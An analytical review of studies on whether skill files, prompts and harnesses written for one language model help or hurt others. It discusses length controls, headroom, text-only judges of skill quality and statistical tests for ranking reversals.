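None of this shows how well a rewritten library works for other models, because MASA's published results don't include scores for one model using the library written for another. If Qwen3-8B did just as well with the library written for Qwen3-32B, the gain would come from better writing in general, not from a better fit to the model. This is a real possibility, since the spreadsheet skills that Lan and colleagues rewrote for one model helped a stronger one.

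### Content and expression

Because the three original versions share their principles, the reversal between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B concerns how the advice is expressed. It is compatible with the view that the same advice is equally useful to both models but works best in a different form for each.

However, expression and content are hard to separate. The detailed entry on heating food lists two common mistakes and gives an exact order for opening the microwave, putting the food in and taking it out. A model without this information would gain something from the detailed entry that the concise one doesn't provide.

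The libraries that MASA produced also differ in content. When a WebShop product doesn't come in the colour the customer wants, the rule in Qwen3-4B's skill is to leave the product immediately, while the rule in Qwen3-8B's skill is to buy the closest colour, since a partial match earns partial credit. Each rule counters the receiver's own habit, because Qwen3-4B tended to guess at similar colours and Qwen3-8B tended to give up on products too easily. Nobody has swapped the rules to test whether each suits only the model it was written for. If each does, then the usefulness of some advice depends on the model that receives it, however the advice is phrased.

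A direct test would vary content and expression separately. Write gain(c, e, r) for the gain of receiver r from content c in expression e, and give each content its best chance with each receiver:

best(c, r) = the largest gain(c, e, r) over all the expressions e tested

If content has a common worth, the contents should rank in the same order by best(c, r) for every receiver, even where receivers prefer different expressions. A tester could take three procedures for household tasks, one complete, one missing its final check and one with a poor search strategy, and write each at three levels of detail. Testing four receivers would take 36 guided runs and four baselines. The tester would need to choose each receiver's best expression of each procedure on one set of tasks and measure the gain on another, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

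The same experiment would need to control for length. The detailed version in Yu and colleagues' study is several times as long as the concise one, and length alone may partly explain why Qwen3-8B did worse with it.

### Separating length from content

Yang and Fan included such a control in WebDev-Skills-Bench, their benchmark for web development skills. They took 31 public skills and 50 projects from an existing coding benchmark, each a chain of 20 tasks that build on one another. They each judged all 1,550 combinations of skill and project and kept the 117 in which the skill directly covers the project's main technology. Four models then attempted those combinations three times each, with no skill, with the matching skill, and with an irrelevant skill within 5% of the matching skill's length. The score is the share of tasks a model passes within two attempts.

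The control splits each gain into two parts:

- length effect = score with the irrelevant skill − score alone
- content effect = score with the matching skill − score with the irrelevant skill

The two add up to the ordinary gain. The table shows averages in percentage points and the share of combinations in which the matching skill raised the score.

| Model | Gain | Length effect | Content effect | Combinations that gained |
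|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 | 30% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 | 36% |

On average, every model did worse with the skills, so the overall effects differ only in size. Yang and Fan attribute the losses to different causes in different models. Longer prompts seem to distract Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Coder, since an irrelevant skill causes most or all of their loss. Length does almost no harm to GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek, and Yang and Fan conclude that the skills' content misleads them. The evidence for this second conclusion is weaker, because the length effects for Sonnet and Qwen3-Coder are statistically distinguishable from zero, but Yang and Fan give no such result for the content losses of about one point.

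"Content" here means everything about the matching skill except its length, including wording and layout, so a negative content effect could come from good advice in a form that doesn't suit the model.

Averages can hide reversals, so Yang and Fan also checked whether combinations that helped one model tended to help another. The correlations between models' gains across the 117 combinations ranged from −0.08 to +0.12. In 74% of combinations, the skill raised at least one model's score and lowered at least one other's. All four models gained in only 1%, and all four lost in 4%. These percentages are close to what we would expect if each model's result were independent, in which case about 70% of combinations would help some models and hurt others.

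A purely relational view predicts independent results, although sufficiently noisy measurements would look the same. The correlation also compares combinations across different projects, whereas someone choosing a skill has one project and, in this benchmark, about two or three matching skills. The correlations don't show how often the choice among those skills would differ between two models.

The most extreme combination was the database-optimizer skill on a project that uses the lowdb database. With the skill, Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 33% to 67%, while DeepSeek fell from 42% to 20% and Qwen3-Coder from 22% to zero. GPT-5.1 barely changed. The gap between Sonnet's gain and the two losses is 55 points. Taken at face value, the ranking of using the skill against using no skill truly reverses between models. However, this is the most extreme of 117 results, and extreme results tend to shrink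 when someone repeats the experiment.

Scores in this benchmark can easily swing widely because a task that a model fails twice ends the whole chain. In one of Yang and Fan's examples, a model had to build a blog form, and the automatic test couldn't distinguish the form's heading from its button because both contained the words "Create Blog". Claude Sonnet 4 failed its first attempt with or without a skill. Without one, it renamed the button "Submit" and moved on to the next task. With a skill for React, a popular web framework, it chose "Create Blog Post", in line with the skill's rule that a button should name its action, and failed again, which ended the run at the fourth task. This single run accounts for the skill's average effect of −15 points on the project.

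Yang and Fan call this "retry lock-in", meaning that a skill settles choices that the model would otherwise have varied on its second attempt. It could explain why the reliable losses fell on easy tasks, where all four models lost between 4.0 and 10.7 points. A convention that hurts one model may not affect another that would have followed it anyway or that ignores it.

In a smaller experiment, Yang and Fan looked for the parts of a skill that affect models differently. They took five combinations in which the skill helped on average and removed the positive rules, the warnings, or the example code. The examples added 8.3 points for DeepSeek, 3.7 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.7 for GPT-5.1, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score by 15.3. Yang and Fan consider Sonnet the strongest of the four and suggest that the examples kept it from better solutions of its own. With only five combinations, that explanation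 is tentative, but it is useful to skill writers, who can give every model the rules and make the examples optional.

### Room for improvement

A strong model may gain less from guidance simply because it makes fewer mistakes without it. *Headroom* is the share of tasks a receiver fails without help, or 1 minus its unaided score. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that headroom predicted gains quite well.

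In the experiments, a "builder" model wrote a harness for a weaker "target" model. A harness could include prompts, code that sorted questions by type, and rules that answered some questions without calling the target. The tests were four sets of questions about what characters in a story believe or want. Each builder worked with 5% of the questions, then submitted its harness for testing on the full sets.

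Five builders wrote harnesses for two targets. The harnesses raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 48.8% to 75.0% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 76.1% to 87.1%. Across all combinations of builder, question set and target, the correlation between headroom and gain was 0.75. Harnesses lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's score in nine of the 20 combinations of builder and question set, mostly on sets where it was already doing well, and never lowered GPT-5.4-mini's. On one set, Gemini 3.5 Flash's average fell from 98% to 96%.

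Part of the correlation is built in, because the unaided score counts towards the headroom and is also subtracted to get the gain. Suppose that a harness answers every question by code. The final score is then a fixed number s(a), whichever model is inside, and

gain(a, r) = s(a) − score(r alone)

The gain rises one-for-one with headroom and is negative for any receiver that would have scored above s(a) without a harness. All receivers still rank such harnesses in the same order, because the order depends only on s(a). The BigToM question set came close to this case. In the harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini that kept records, code answered about 94% of BigToM questions. Both targets scored about 50% on BigToM without a harness, and both gained about 40 points with one.

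So headroom can explain why guidance helps a weak model and harms a strong one, even if the same guidance is better for both. The builders' results mostly fit this. When the five builders are ranked by the average gain from their harnesses, eight of the ten pairs fall in the same order on both targets, and in the other two pairs the builders' gains were close on at least one target. But the builders wrote a new harness for each target, so this compares builders rather than fixed texts.

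Headroom doesn't explain the reversal Yu and colleagues found. Without the skills, Qwen3-8B failed 68% of the ALFWorld tasks, more than Qwen3-14B did, so it had more to gain from the detailed skills, but it lost 15 points when given them.

### Rules that stopped helping

*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) proposes a different reason why strong models do badly with guidance, which is that they take restrictive rules too literally. Khan tested three OpenAI models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, using three prompts. The first contained only the problem, and the second added a request to think step by step. The third, which Khan calls "Sculpting", described the model as a pure mathematical reasoning engine and forbade it to use common sense or outside knowledge.

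| Model | Problems | Problem only | Step by step | Sculpting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 100 | 86.0 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
| gpt-4o | 100 | 88.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| gpt-5 | 100 | 97.0 | 99.0 | 97.0 |
| gpt-5 | 1,317 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 94.0 |

Khan calls the change between gpt-4o and gpt-5 the "Prompting Inversion". Of the two longer prompts, gpt-4o did better with Sculpting and gpt-5 did better with the plain request. Sculpting's gain over the bare problem shrank from 9 points with gpt-4o to zero with gpt-5, so this isn't a case of negative transfer.

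The evidence for the ranking on gpt-5 is much better than the evidence for the ranking on gpt-4o. On the full set, gpt-5 solved 31 more problems with the step-by-step request than with Sculpting. On gpt-4o, Sculpting led by four problems in 100, in one run. That lead may also be partly due to the grading program, which searched first for the words "Final Answer:" and, if they were missing, usually took the last number in the response. Only the Sculpting prompt included an instruction to write those words.

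According to Khan, the rules keep gpt-4o from making irrelevant assumptions but lead gpt-5 to misread ordinary English. One problem says that Ben's phone is "two times older" than Suzy's, which is a year old. Gpt-5 correctly took this to mean two years with the step-by-step prompt, but one year plus two with Sculpting. A ban on common sense could well cause this mistake, but the evidence is thin, because gpt-5 made only three errors with Sculpting on the 100 problems Khan analysed. Some of the evidence for gpt-4o is weaker still, as Khan's examples of harmful assumptions include a problem about sprints that gpt-4o got right.

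Khan expects the best prompts to become simpler as models improve. The Qwen3 and Gemma3 results make this doubtful as a general rule, since the largest model in each family did best with the longest instructions. These results may not conflict with Khan's, however. GPT-5 already solved 94% of the problems alone and needed little explanation, whereas Qwen3-32B completed only about a third of its tasks. Prompts can also be longer for different reasons, either because they supply missing steps or because they forbid useful habits.

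### Prompts moved from one model to another

A prompt written for one model may not work as well on another, and *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence of why. The researchers gave eleven models yes/no questions about short passages, then removed one sentence at a time and measured how much each model's confidence changed. They compared pairs of models by r², the share of variation in one model's results that a straight line can predict from the other's. The median was 0.72 for confidence in the answer, but 0.45 for the effects of removing sentences. Two models can therefore agree on an answer and still depend on different parts of the prompt. If the same is true of instructions, a sentence that strongly affects one model may hardly affect another. Similar models agreed much more closely, with an r² of 0.83 for two 70-billion-parameter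 versions of Llama.

Prompts tuned for one model have often worked fairly well on others. In Lesort and colleagues' chess study, where most transfers raised the average score, four of the receiving models improved significantly with prompts that an optimiser had tuned for another model. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) tested ten system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's request, designed to make creative writing more varied and original. The researchers found these prompts by searching on Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and gave them unedited to three larger models, where they kept between 84% and 112% of the diversity and novelty gains achieved by prompts found on those models. In the opposite direction, prompts from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B still increased diversity on Qwen3-1.7B, but kept only 64–67% of the gain. The smallest model's prompts worked about as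 well on the larger models as their own did, which is closer to dominance than to a reversal.

Earlier work more often compared whole rankings of prompts. Vera Zúñiga's *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Cao and colleagues that models' rankings of prompts agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's W of 0.238. W is 1 when all models rank the prompts identically, and about 1 divided by the number of models when the rankings are unrelated, which is 0.25 for four models and 0.10 for ten. A W of 0.238 therefore means weak agreement at best. Low agreement also doesn't show how much a wrong choice of prompt would hurt performance, because models can rank nearly equal prompts in quite different orders.

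Vera Zúñiga's own experiment has no task. It feeds a model two random tokens, has it add its most likely next token over and over, and records how often the text ends up repeating one token forever. Adding the same nine-token fragment to the front raised that share to nearly 100% for two models and lowered it to nearly zero for four others. Vera Zúñiga tried several explanations based on the fragment or the type of model, but each failed once the test included more models or texts. The same text therefore pushed models in opposite directions, but the result has limited bearing on skill files because neither outcome counts as better performance, and most of the models stopped showing the behaviour once they could see the last 16 tokens instead of two.

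An older result that Vera Zúñiga cites is more relevant to content and expression. In 2022, Lu and colleagues varied only the order of the worked examples in a prompt. The rankings of those orders for a model with 2.7 billion parameters and one with 175 billion had a correlation of just 0.05. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with one size of GPT-2 and 51.6% with another.

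## Whether usefulness can be judged from the text alone

If guidance is good whichever model receives it, a reader who doesn't know the receiver should be able to pick the better of two skills more often than chance. Huang and colleagues tested this in their study of skills that models write from experience. Their judge did no better than chance until they gave it three criteria, which they had derived from the same results.

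### Where the skills came from

Six models served as receivers, and all but Qwen3.5-9B, which couldn't follow the writing procedure reliably, also served as writers. The tasks covered five domains: household tasks in ALFWorld, spreadsheets, software bugs, web search and tool calling. In each domain, a receiver first attempted one set of tasks. The writer noted up to three patterns of success or failure in each attempt, merged the notes in groups of ten until one set remained, and turned that set into one skill of at most 3,000 characters. The receiver then attempted a separate set of tasks three times, with the skill in its prompt.

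This produced 150 gains, of which 37 (25%) were negative. The negative share ranged from 13% on spreadsheets and software bugs to 47% on ALFWorld. A model's ability at the tasks did not reliably predict how helpful its skills were. On spreadsheets, GPT-5.4 had the highest unaided score but wrote the least helpful skills, which added 1.7 points on average. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved only 25% of the tasks without help, yet its skills added 5.9 points.

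We can't determine from these 150 gains whether usefulness belongs to the text, because no two receivers had the same text. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 gained from all five writers' skills, while both Qwen models lost performance on average. The Qwen models may use guidance badly, or their own attempts may have given the writers little useful material. In a smaller experiment, Huang and colleagues varied the share of successful attempts that a writer saw, and skills written only from failures were consistently the worst.

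The transfer test holds the text fixed by giving all six receivers the same two spreadsheet skills. The skill based on GPT-5.4's attempts helped every receiver. The one based on Qwen3.5-9B's attempts lowered GPT-5.4's score, although it had raised Qwen3.5-9B's by 3.2 points in the main experiment. A judge that preferred the first skill would have been right, at least for GPT-5.4. But the judge in the study compared only skills written for the same receiver, so it never compared these two.

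Huang and colleagues also read the spreadsheet runs to see how skills changed the models' behaviour. GPT-5.4 more often calculated results in Python instead of leaving formulas in the cells, which made its answers more reliable. Qwen3.5-9B switched to a more careful editing method that preserved the workbooks' structure, but it made more mistakes carrying it out. A reader could recognise the careful method as good practice without knowing that this model would apply it poorly.

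### A judge with no criteria

Layout had no detectable effect. Huang and colleagues rewrote one spreadsheet skill as a numbered list, bullet points, a checklist and prose, and none of six receivers did reliably better with any of the four. Changing the writer made a significant difference for five of the six. (This concerns layout only, not the level of detail that mattered so much to the Qwen3 models on ALFWorld.)

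GPT-5.4 then acted as the judge. It read a one-sentence description of the domain and two skills by different writers, and had to choose the one that would produce better performance. It voted nine times on each of 151 pairs. In every pair, the two skills' gains differed by more than half a point.

The majority vote picked the better skill in 46.4% of pairs, which is indistinguishable from guessing. When the two skills' gains differed by five points or more, it was right only 15.8% of the time. Huang and colleagues conclude that the skill that reads better often performs worse.

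That is a strong claim to base on so few pairs. The published gains include about 153 pairs above the half-point threshold in ALFWorld, spreadsheets and software bugs, and about 260 across all five domains, so the judge probably saw only those three domains. In those three, about 20 pairs have a gap of five points or more, nearly all from spreadsheets, and an accuracy of 15.8% matches three right answers out of 19. Random guessing would do that badly only about once in 450 tries, but the pairs aren't independent, since one very good or very bad skill appears in several of them.

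The GPT judge may also rate GPT-written text more highly than other text. In about 12 of those 20 pairs, a GPT model wrote the worse skill and a Gemini or Qwen model wrote the better one, while the opposite is true in only three. A judge with this bias would get most of these pairs wrong even if well-written skills were no worse in general. Repeating the test with a judge from another company would help settle this.

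### Criteria taken from the results

Huang and colleagues next had GPT-5.4 examine 17 pairs with large gaps and list what the better skill did differently. It merged its notes into seven features, of which three matched the measured gains best:

- The skill explains why agents fail, not just that they fail.
- Its steps name the actual objects and tools.
- It forbids specific harmful actions.

Taken singly, each feature favoured the better skill in about 65% of comparisons.

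Two spreadsheet skills for GPT-5.4 illustrate the difference. The better one, which added 14.7 points, warns that nothing in these tests will calculate a formula written into a cell, so the agent should work out the value in Python and write that instead. It also recommends deleting rows from the bottom up, so that the rows still to be deleted keep their numbers. The other skill, which added 4.3 points, advises the agent to "resolve the contract before coding" and to edit minimally. Most people would agree with that advice, but it doesn't prevent either mistake.

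With the three criteria, the judge's accuracy rose to 73.8%, and it got most of the pairs with the widest gaps right. This figure may be inflated, because the criteria came from high-gap pairs in the same matrix and the judge was scored on the same 151 pairs. If all 17 of those high-gap pairs were among the 151 and the judge got every one right, it would still be right on about 70% of the rest. The remaining pairs aren't an independent test either, because some involve the same skills and the choice of three features out of seven also depended on the measured gains.

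A separate experiment is more convincing because it measured new skills. Huang and colleagues added the three criteria to the writer's instructions and tested the resulting skills on three receivers in three domains. All nine scores were higher than with the original skills, by 1.55 points on average. Most of the gain came from spreadsheets, where scores rose by 2.3 to 3.7 points. The other six scores rose by about 0.7 points on average.

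For comparison, they tried seven criteria that GPT-5.4 had proposed without seeing any results, including clarity, completeness and a neutral tone. With these, scores fell in six of the nine cases and by 0.59 points on average. A six-point drop in one spreadsheet result accounts for the whole average loss, so the generic criteria look useless rather than harmful.

The improvement for all three receivers suggests that some features of a text help more than one model. But the domains and receivers had also been used to build the original matrix, and the texts still differed between receivers. The improved skills also didn't always beat using no skill. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-35B scored 54.1% with the improved skill and 57.2% with none.

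### Why other judges did better or worse

Scores based on text alone predicted almost none of the guidance's usefulness in one study and a good deal of it in others. Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues at NVIDIA had a model rate skill documents on criteria such as clear instructions, good examples and professional tone (*Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*, 2026). Over 62 skills, the rank correlation between these ratings and the measured lift was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.22. An automatic check of each document's structure predicted lift no better. However, each skill had its own tasks, which could hide a real link between text and usefulness. A mediocre skill for tasks that an agent can't do alone may produce more lift than an excellent skill for easy tasks.

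At the other extreme, *SkillEval* reports correlations of about 0.78 between text scores and gains on SkillsBench. Its method starts with pairs of documents in which one is weaker in a single property, such as technical detail. It records the internal activations of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, as the model processes each document. The average difference between the activations for the stronger and weaker versions gives a direction in the model's internal space, and a new document's score is its position along that direction. The documents compared on SkillsBench included both strong and weak versions, and recognizing a skill whose details have been removed is probably easier than choosing between two skills that were both written to be useful. The gains were also measured with only one receiver, GPT-5.5 in Codex.

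In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) also found high agreement. Their judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored each skill separately on five questions, such as whether it describes a reusable procedure or hard-codes the details of particular tasks. They then compared every pair of finished skills on six benchmarks. The skill the judge scored higher also had the higher test score in 108 of 126 pairs (86%).

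That result includes their own method, GSO, which keeps a guide to writing skills and writes a new skill for each task. GSO had the best test score on every benchmark, but it could also retry each task once, so the text that the judge read wasn't the only reason for its success. On SpreadsheetBench, the judge agreed with the tests on 13 of 21 pairs. Six of those 13 pairs included GSO, which came first on both measures. Among the six ordinary skills, the judge was right on seven of 15 pairs, about the same rate as Huang and colleagues' judge without criteria.

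Some faults are still visible in the text. Piao and colleagues found that skills that did badly on new tasks often turned a fix for one training task into a rule for all of them. One edit took an instruction to create a summary file when the task requires it and made it apply to every task. The training score rose by 5 points and the test score fell by 5. The judge correctly rated this edit harmful, but it gave the same rating to an edit from the same run that added general checks and raised the test score by 10 points. Across 45 single edits, the rank correlation between the judge's predictions and the actual effects was 0.39 on spreadsheet tasks and about zero on biomedical tasks.

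A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. In *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave nearly the same ratings when it judged the work again. It rated work done with a particular coding skill at 14.4 out of 20 and work done without it at 4.6, but the apparent benefit disappeared when the researchers ran code written by the same model. *SkillGenBench* (2026) likewise found that automatic checks of skill files didn't match whether the skills succeeded when run.

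### Explanations scored by readers and by students

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) scores explanations of question-answering models in two ways. In the first, another model receives the question-answering model's answer to one question about a passage, then predicts that model's answer to a different question about the same passage, with or without the explanation. In the second, as in Pruthi and colleagues' test, a small student model trains on the question-answering model's answers, with or without the explanations.

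Hong and Roth call the predicting model a judge, but it uses the explanations rather than rating them. That makes it a receiver too, so the comparison is between a receiver that reads the explanations and one that trains on them. The table shows percentage-point gains in exact matches for explanations of Llama-3-8B's answers.

| Explanation | GPT-5-mini reads | DeepSeek-R1 reads | Student trains |
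|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +17.9 | +15.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +3.9 | −1.0 |
| Sentence plus key word | +8.9 | +3.9 | −1.0 |
| Justification written after answering | +3.2 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| Fluent rewrite of the influential evidence | +1.7 | +0.6 | −0.7 |
| Key word only | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.8 |

The six types rank in the same order for the two readers, although the gains are very unequal and sentence and sentence-plus-word are nearly tied for DeepSeek-R1. Step-by-step reasoning has the same rank for the student, but the influential sentence, second-best for GPT-5-mini, gives the student almost no gain. The student's other gains are all within about a point of zero, so their order means little.

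Hong and Roth also calculated how well the two kinds of score agreed for each type of explanation across three question-answering models. Agreement was strongest for step-by-step reasoning and weak or negative for explanations built from templates, such as the influential sentence. Each correlation was calculated from only about six values, so the contrast in the table is better evidence.

The fluent rewrites put the templates' selected evidence into smoother prose, but they helped both readers less than a plain quotation of the sentence did. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' doubts about judging by style.

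### The most that one ranking can get right

A judge who doesn't know the receiver has to give the same answer for all of them. Suppose two receivers use the same texts and disagree about which is better in a share d of the pairs. The judge can be right for both receivers on the remaining pairs, but for only one of them where they disagree, so

average accuracy ≤ 1 − d/2

If the two receivers' preferences are unrelated, d is one half and the limit is 75%. With six unrelated receivers, the limit is about 66%. A judge who clearly beat the relevant limit would therefore show that the receivers' rankings partly agree. Falling short would show much less, because the judge might have judged poorly.

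None of the experiments with text judges directly tests whether different receivers would rank the same skills the same way. Each of Huang and colleagues' pairs has only one receiver, so their 73.8% figure doesn't measure this. Piao and colleagues and *SkillEval* each used one receiver throughout. A suitable test would give the same few dozen skills to several receivers and compare a blind judge's choices with each receiver's results. The judge's criteria would be chosen using a different set of skills.

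Even with a perfect ranking of texts, a developer wouldn't know whether to use the best one. Han and colleagues suggest that a skill helps when it supplies a procedure the agent would otherwise leave out, and does harm when its templates override the task's own instructions. A careful reader who has the task can spot templates that conflict with it, but can't tell from the skill alone whether the agent would leave out the procedure without it.

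The harness also matters. When Huang and colleagues repeated some of the spreadsheet tests in Codex, GPT-5.4 lost 5.5 points with a skill written by GPT-5.4-mini. The same pair of models had gained 9 points in the simpler harness of the main experiment.

Asking the receiving model is not a reliable way to judge whether guidance will help it. In *When Does a Skill Add Value?* (2026), models decided before each task whether a skill would help. In 14 of 15 test settings, they chose to use the skill on more than 91% of tasks, although the same skills helped on some tasks and did harm on others. In all 15 settings, a score based on the gains measured on six similar tasks was better at distinguishing the tasks where a skill helped from those where it did harm.

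## Telling a real reversal from noise, ceilings and the choice of scale

If two artefacts are equally useless, their measured gains will still fall in opposite orders on two models about half the time. With six models, the order will be the same on all of them only about one time in 32. A gain matrix can therefore contain many reversals that are all due to chance.

### How large the error is

Suppose a model solves half of 200 tasks. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the tasks in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool, which gives this score a standard error of

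√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 points

With a standard error of 3.5 points, the measured score will fall within about 7 points of the true score 95% of the time. If the baseline has an independent error of the same size, the standard error of the gain is √(3.5² + 3.5²) = 5.0 points, so an artefact that has no effect will appear to help or harm by at least 5 points nearly a third of the time.

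Pairing the results by task reduces this error, because a task that is hard without the artefact is usually hard with it too:

SE(gain) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × correlation × SE₁ × SE₂)

The standard error falls from 5.0 points to 3.5 when the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.5. For pass/fail tasks, the standard error is roughly √(tasks repaired + tasks broken) divided by the total number of tasks. An artefact that repairs 30 of 200 tasks and breaks 14 gains 8 points, with a standard error of 3.3.

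Repeating the runs also helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates *prediction noise*, which arises because a model answers the same question differently each time, from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over runs removes only prediction noise. Without pairing or averaging, two models that score about 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, must differ by 11 points to be statistically distinguishable. Either step alone reduces this to 8 points, and both together reduce it to between 2 and 4. Wang compares models, but the same reasoning applies to comparing two artefacts on one model.

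In a gain matrix, prediction noise makes receivers' results disagree because it is separate for every run, but data noise can make them agree because all receivers attempt the same tasks. If a spreadsheet test happens to include many tasks about deleting rows, a skill with good advice on deleting rows may look better than its rivals for every receiver. A skill's apparent dominance on a small set of tasks can therefore be due to chance too.

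Related tasks also provide less information than the same number of independent tasks. On DROP, a reading test in which many questions share a passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled when he accounted for the grouping. Yang and Fan's chained tasks have a similar problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

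All the gains in one row of the matrix also share a baseline. If a model happens to do 4 points worse than usual without guidance, every artefact looks 4 points better than it is. That can hide negative transfer, but it can't affect the comparison between two artefacts, because the baseline cancels:

gain(a, r) − gain(b, r) = score(r with a) − score(r with b)

### Picking the best of many artefacts

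Suppose that a developer tests 20 useless artefacts on 200 tasks, and that the model has an even chance on every task. The best artefact will still score about 6.6 points above 50% on average. If the developer repeats the test on a second model, there are 19 chances in 20 that a different artefact will win, with a similar apparent gain. A table of the two winners would look roughly like this:

| Receiver | First model's winner | Second model's winner |
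|---|---|---|
| First model | +6.6 | 0 |
| Second model | 0 | +6.6 |

This seemingly strong reversal comes entirely from picking each winner by its luck on one model. Studies that tune a prompt for each model and then swap the prompts can produce the same false reversal if they report the scores used to choose the winners. Retesting the winners on fresh tasks avoids this, as Lan and colleagues did with separate validation and test tasks.

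### Ceilings and floors

Tasks that a model almost always solves or almost always fails reveal little about guidance, and they can make up most of a test. In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, Wei-Jung Huang (2026) gave 56 data-science tasks to nine model configurations. Without a skill, the average pass rate was above 80% on 28 tasks and below 30% on 11, leaving 17 in between. On the 14 reporting tasks, the models already passed 97.6% of the time, so a skill could add at most 2.4 percentage points.

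A ceiling alone can't reverse a ranking, but it can push the scores of a good artefact and a mediocre one so close together that small errors put either one first. The best guidance for strong models may then seem to differ from the best guidance for weak ones, when the test was too easy to show which guidance helps strong models more.

### Who gains more, and which text is better

If an artefact takes a weak model from 20% to 30% and a strong one from 90% to 95%, the weak model gains more in percentage points (10 against 5) but less in log-odds (0.54 against 0.75).

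The claim that guidance helps weak models more can be true on one scale and false on another, so anyone who makes it should state the scale. Which of two artefacts is better for a given model doesn't depend on the scale in this way.

Psychologists call it an *interaction* when the effect of one thing depends on another, as when an artefact's gain depends on the receiver. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) argued that the probability of a correct response matters only for what it reflects about some underlying quantity, so researchers have to specify how the two are related. If they know only that one rises with the other, some interactions are *removable*, meaning that they disappear when the scale is stretched in the right way, as with the gains of 10 and 5 points above. A reversal is not removable, because stretching the scale never changes which of two scores is higher.

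### A test for reversals

Since rescaling can't explain a reversal, the main statistical worry is sampling error. The test has to establish that artefact A is better than artefact B for one receiver and that B is better than A for another. A significant difference between one artefact's gains for two models isn't enough, because gains of 10 points and 1 point may well differ significantly without any reversal.

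The statisticians Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published such a test in 1985, for medical trials in which a treatment might help some groups of patients and harm others. For guidance, let D be a receiver's score with A minus its score with B, and let s be the standard error of D. Then calculate two sums:

Q⁺ = Σ (D/s)² over the receivers that did better with A

Q⁻ = Σ (D/s)² over the receivers that did better with B

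The test finds a reversal if the smaller sum exceeds a threshold. At the usual 5% level, the threshold is 2.71 for two receivers and 5.43 for four. With two receivers, both differences must therefore be at least 1.65 standard errors from zero, in opposite directions.

Khan's "Prompting Inversion" does not pass the test, which requires that chance alone would produce the result less than one time in 20. On gpt-4o, the restrictive prompt led to four more correct answers in 100 than the step-by-step prompt. Even if the two prompts' results differed on only those four problems, chance alone would favor the restrictive prompt on all four one time in 16.

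The reversal Yu and colleagues found among the Qwen3 models is less likely to be noise. If we treat all 280 attempts in each condition as independent, the concise skills led the detailed ones by 3.1 standard errors on Qwen3-8B and trailed by 2.6 on Qwen3-14B. Over all four Qwen3 models the smaller sum is 6.9, and a result that strong would occur by chance at most about 2% of the time. But the study had three versions of the skills, and concise against detailed is the clearest of the three comparisons. Allowing for that choice raises the figure to about 7%. The reversal is probably real, though one more experiment on new tasks would make it much more convincing.

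### Unrelated effects or pure noise?

The strongest evidence for the relational view is that the gains Yang and Fan measured on different models were almost uncorrelated. Noise alone can produce low correlations, as the psychologist Charles Spearman showed in 1904 with his formula for *attenuation*:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Reliability is the share of the variation in measured gains that would recur if somebody repeated the measurement. If it is 0.2 for both models, their measured gains would have a correlation of only 0.2 even if their true gains were perfectly correlated. Yang and Fan's largest correlation was 0.12, which would correspond to a true correlation of 0.24 if reliability were 0.5 for both models, and 0.6 if it were 0.2.

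Their six correlations average very close to zero, however, so dividing by a low reliability to correct for noise still gives about zero. Low reliability therefore isn't evidence that the models agree, but it does make agreement harder to rule out. With 117 combinations of skill and project, the average of the six correlations has a standard error of about 0.04, or somewhat more because many combinations share a skill or a project. The data are just about compatible with a true average of 0.075 before correction. After correction, that would be a correlation between models of up to 0.15 if reliability is 0.5, and up to 0.75 if it is 0.1.

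The signs of the gains don't settle this question either. The table shows the percentage of combinations in which each model did better, the same or worse with the skill.

| Model | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30 | 9 | 61 |
| GPT-5.1 | 35 | 20 | 45 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 17 | 35 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 36 | 16 | 48 |

If the four results were independent, all the models would gain in 0.30 × 0.35 × 0.17 × 0.36 = 0.6% of combinations, and all would lose in 0.61 × 0.45 × 0.48 × 0.48 = 6%. In 24% of combinations no model would gain, and in 6% no model would lose, with an overlap of 0.1% where all four tie. That leaves 70% in which at least one model gains and at least one loses. The paper reports that all gain in 1%, all lose in 4%, and some gain while others lose in 74%. The gap between 70% and 74% is about five combinations out of 117, which is no more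 than we would expect by chance.

Either unrelated real effects or pure noise could produce these figures. If the effects are real, developers should test skills on their own model. If they are noise, repeating the same test on the same model would give a different ranking.

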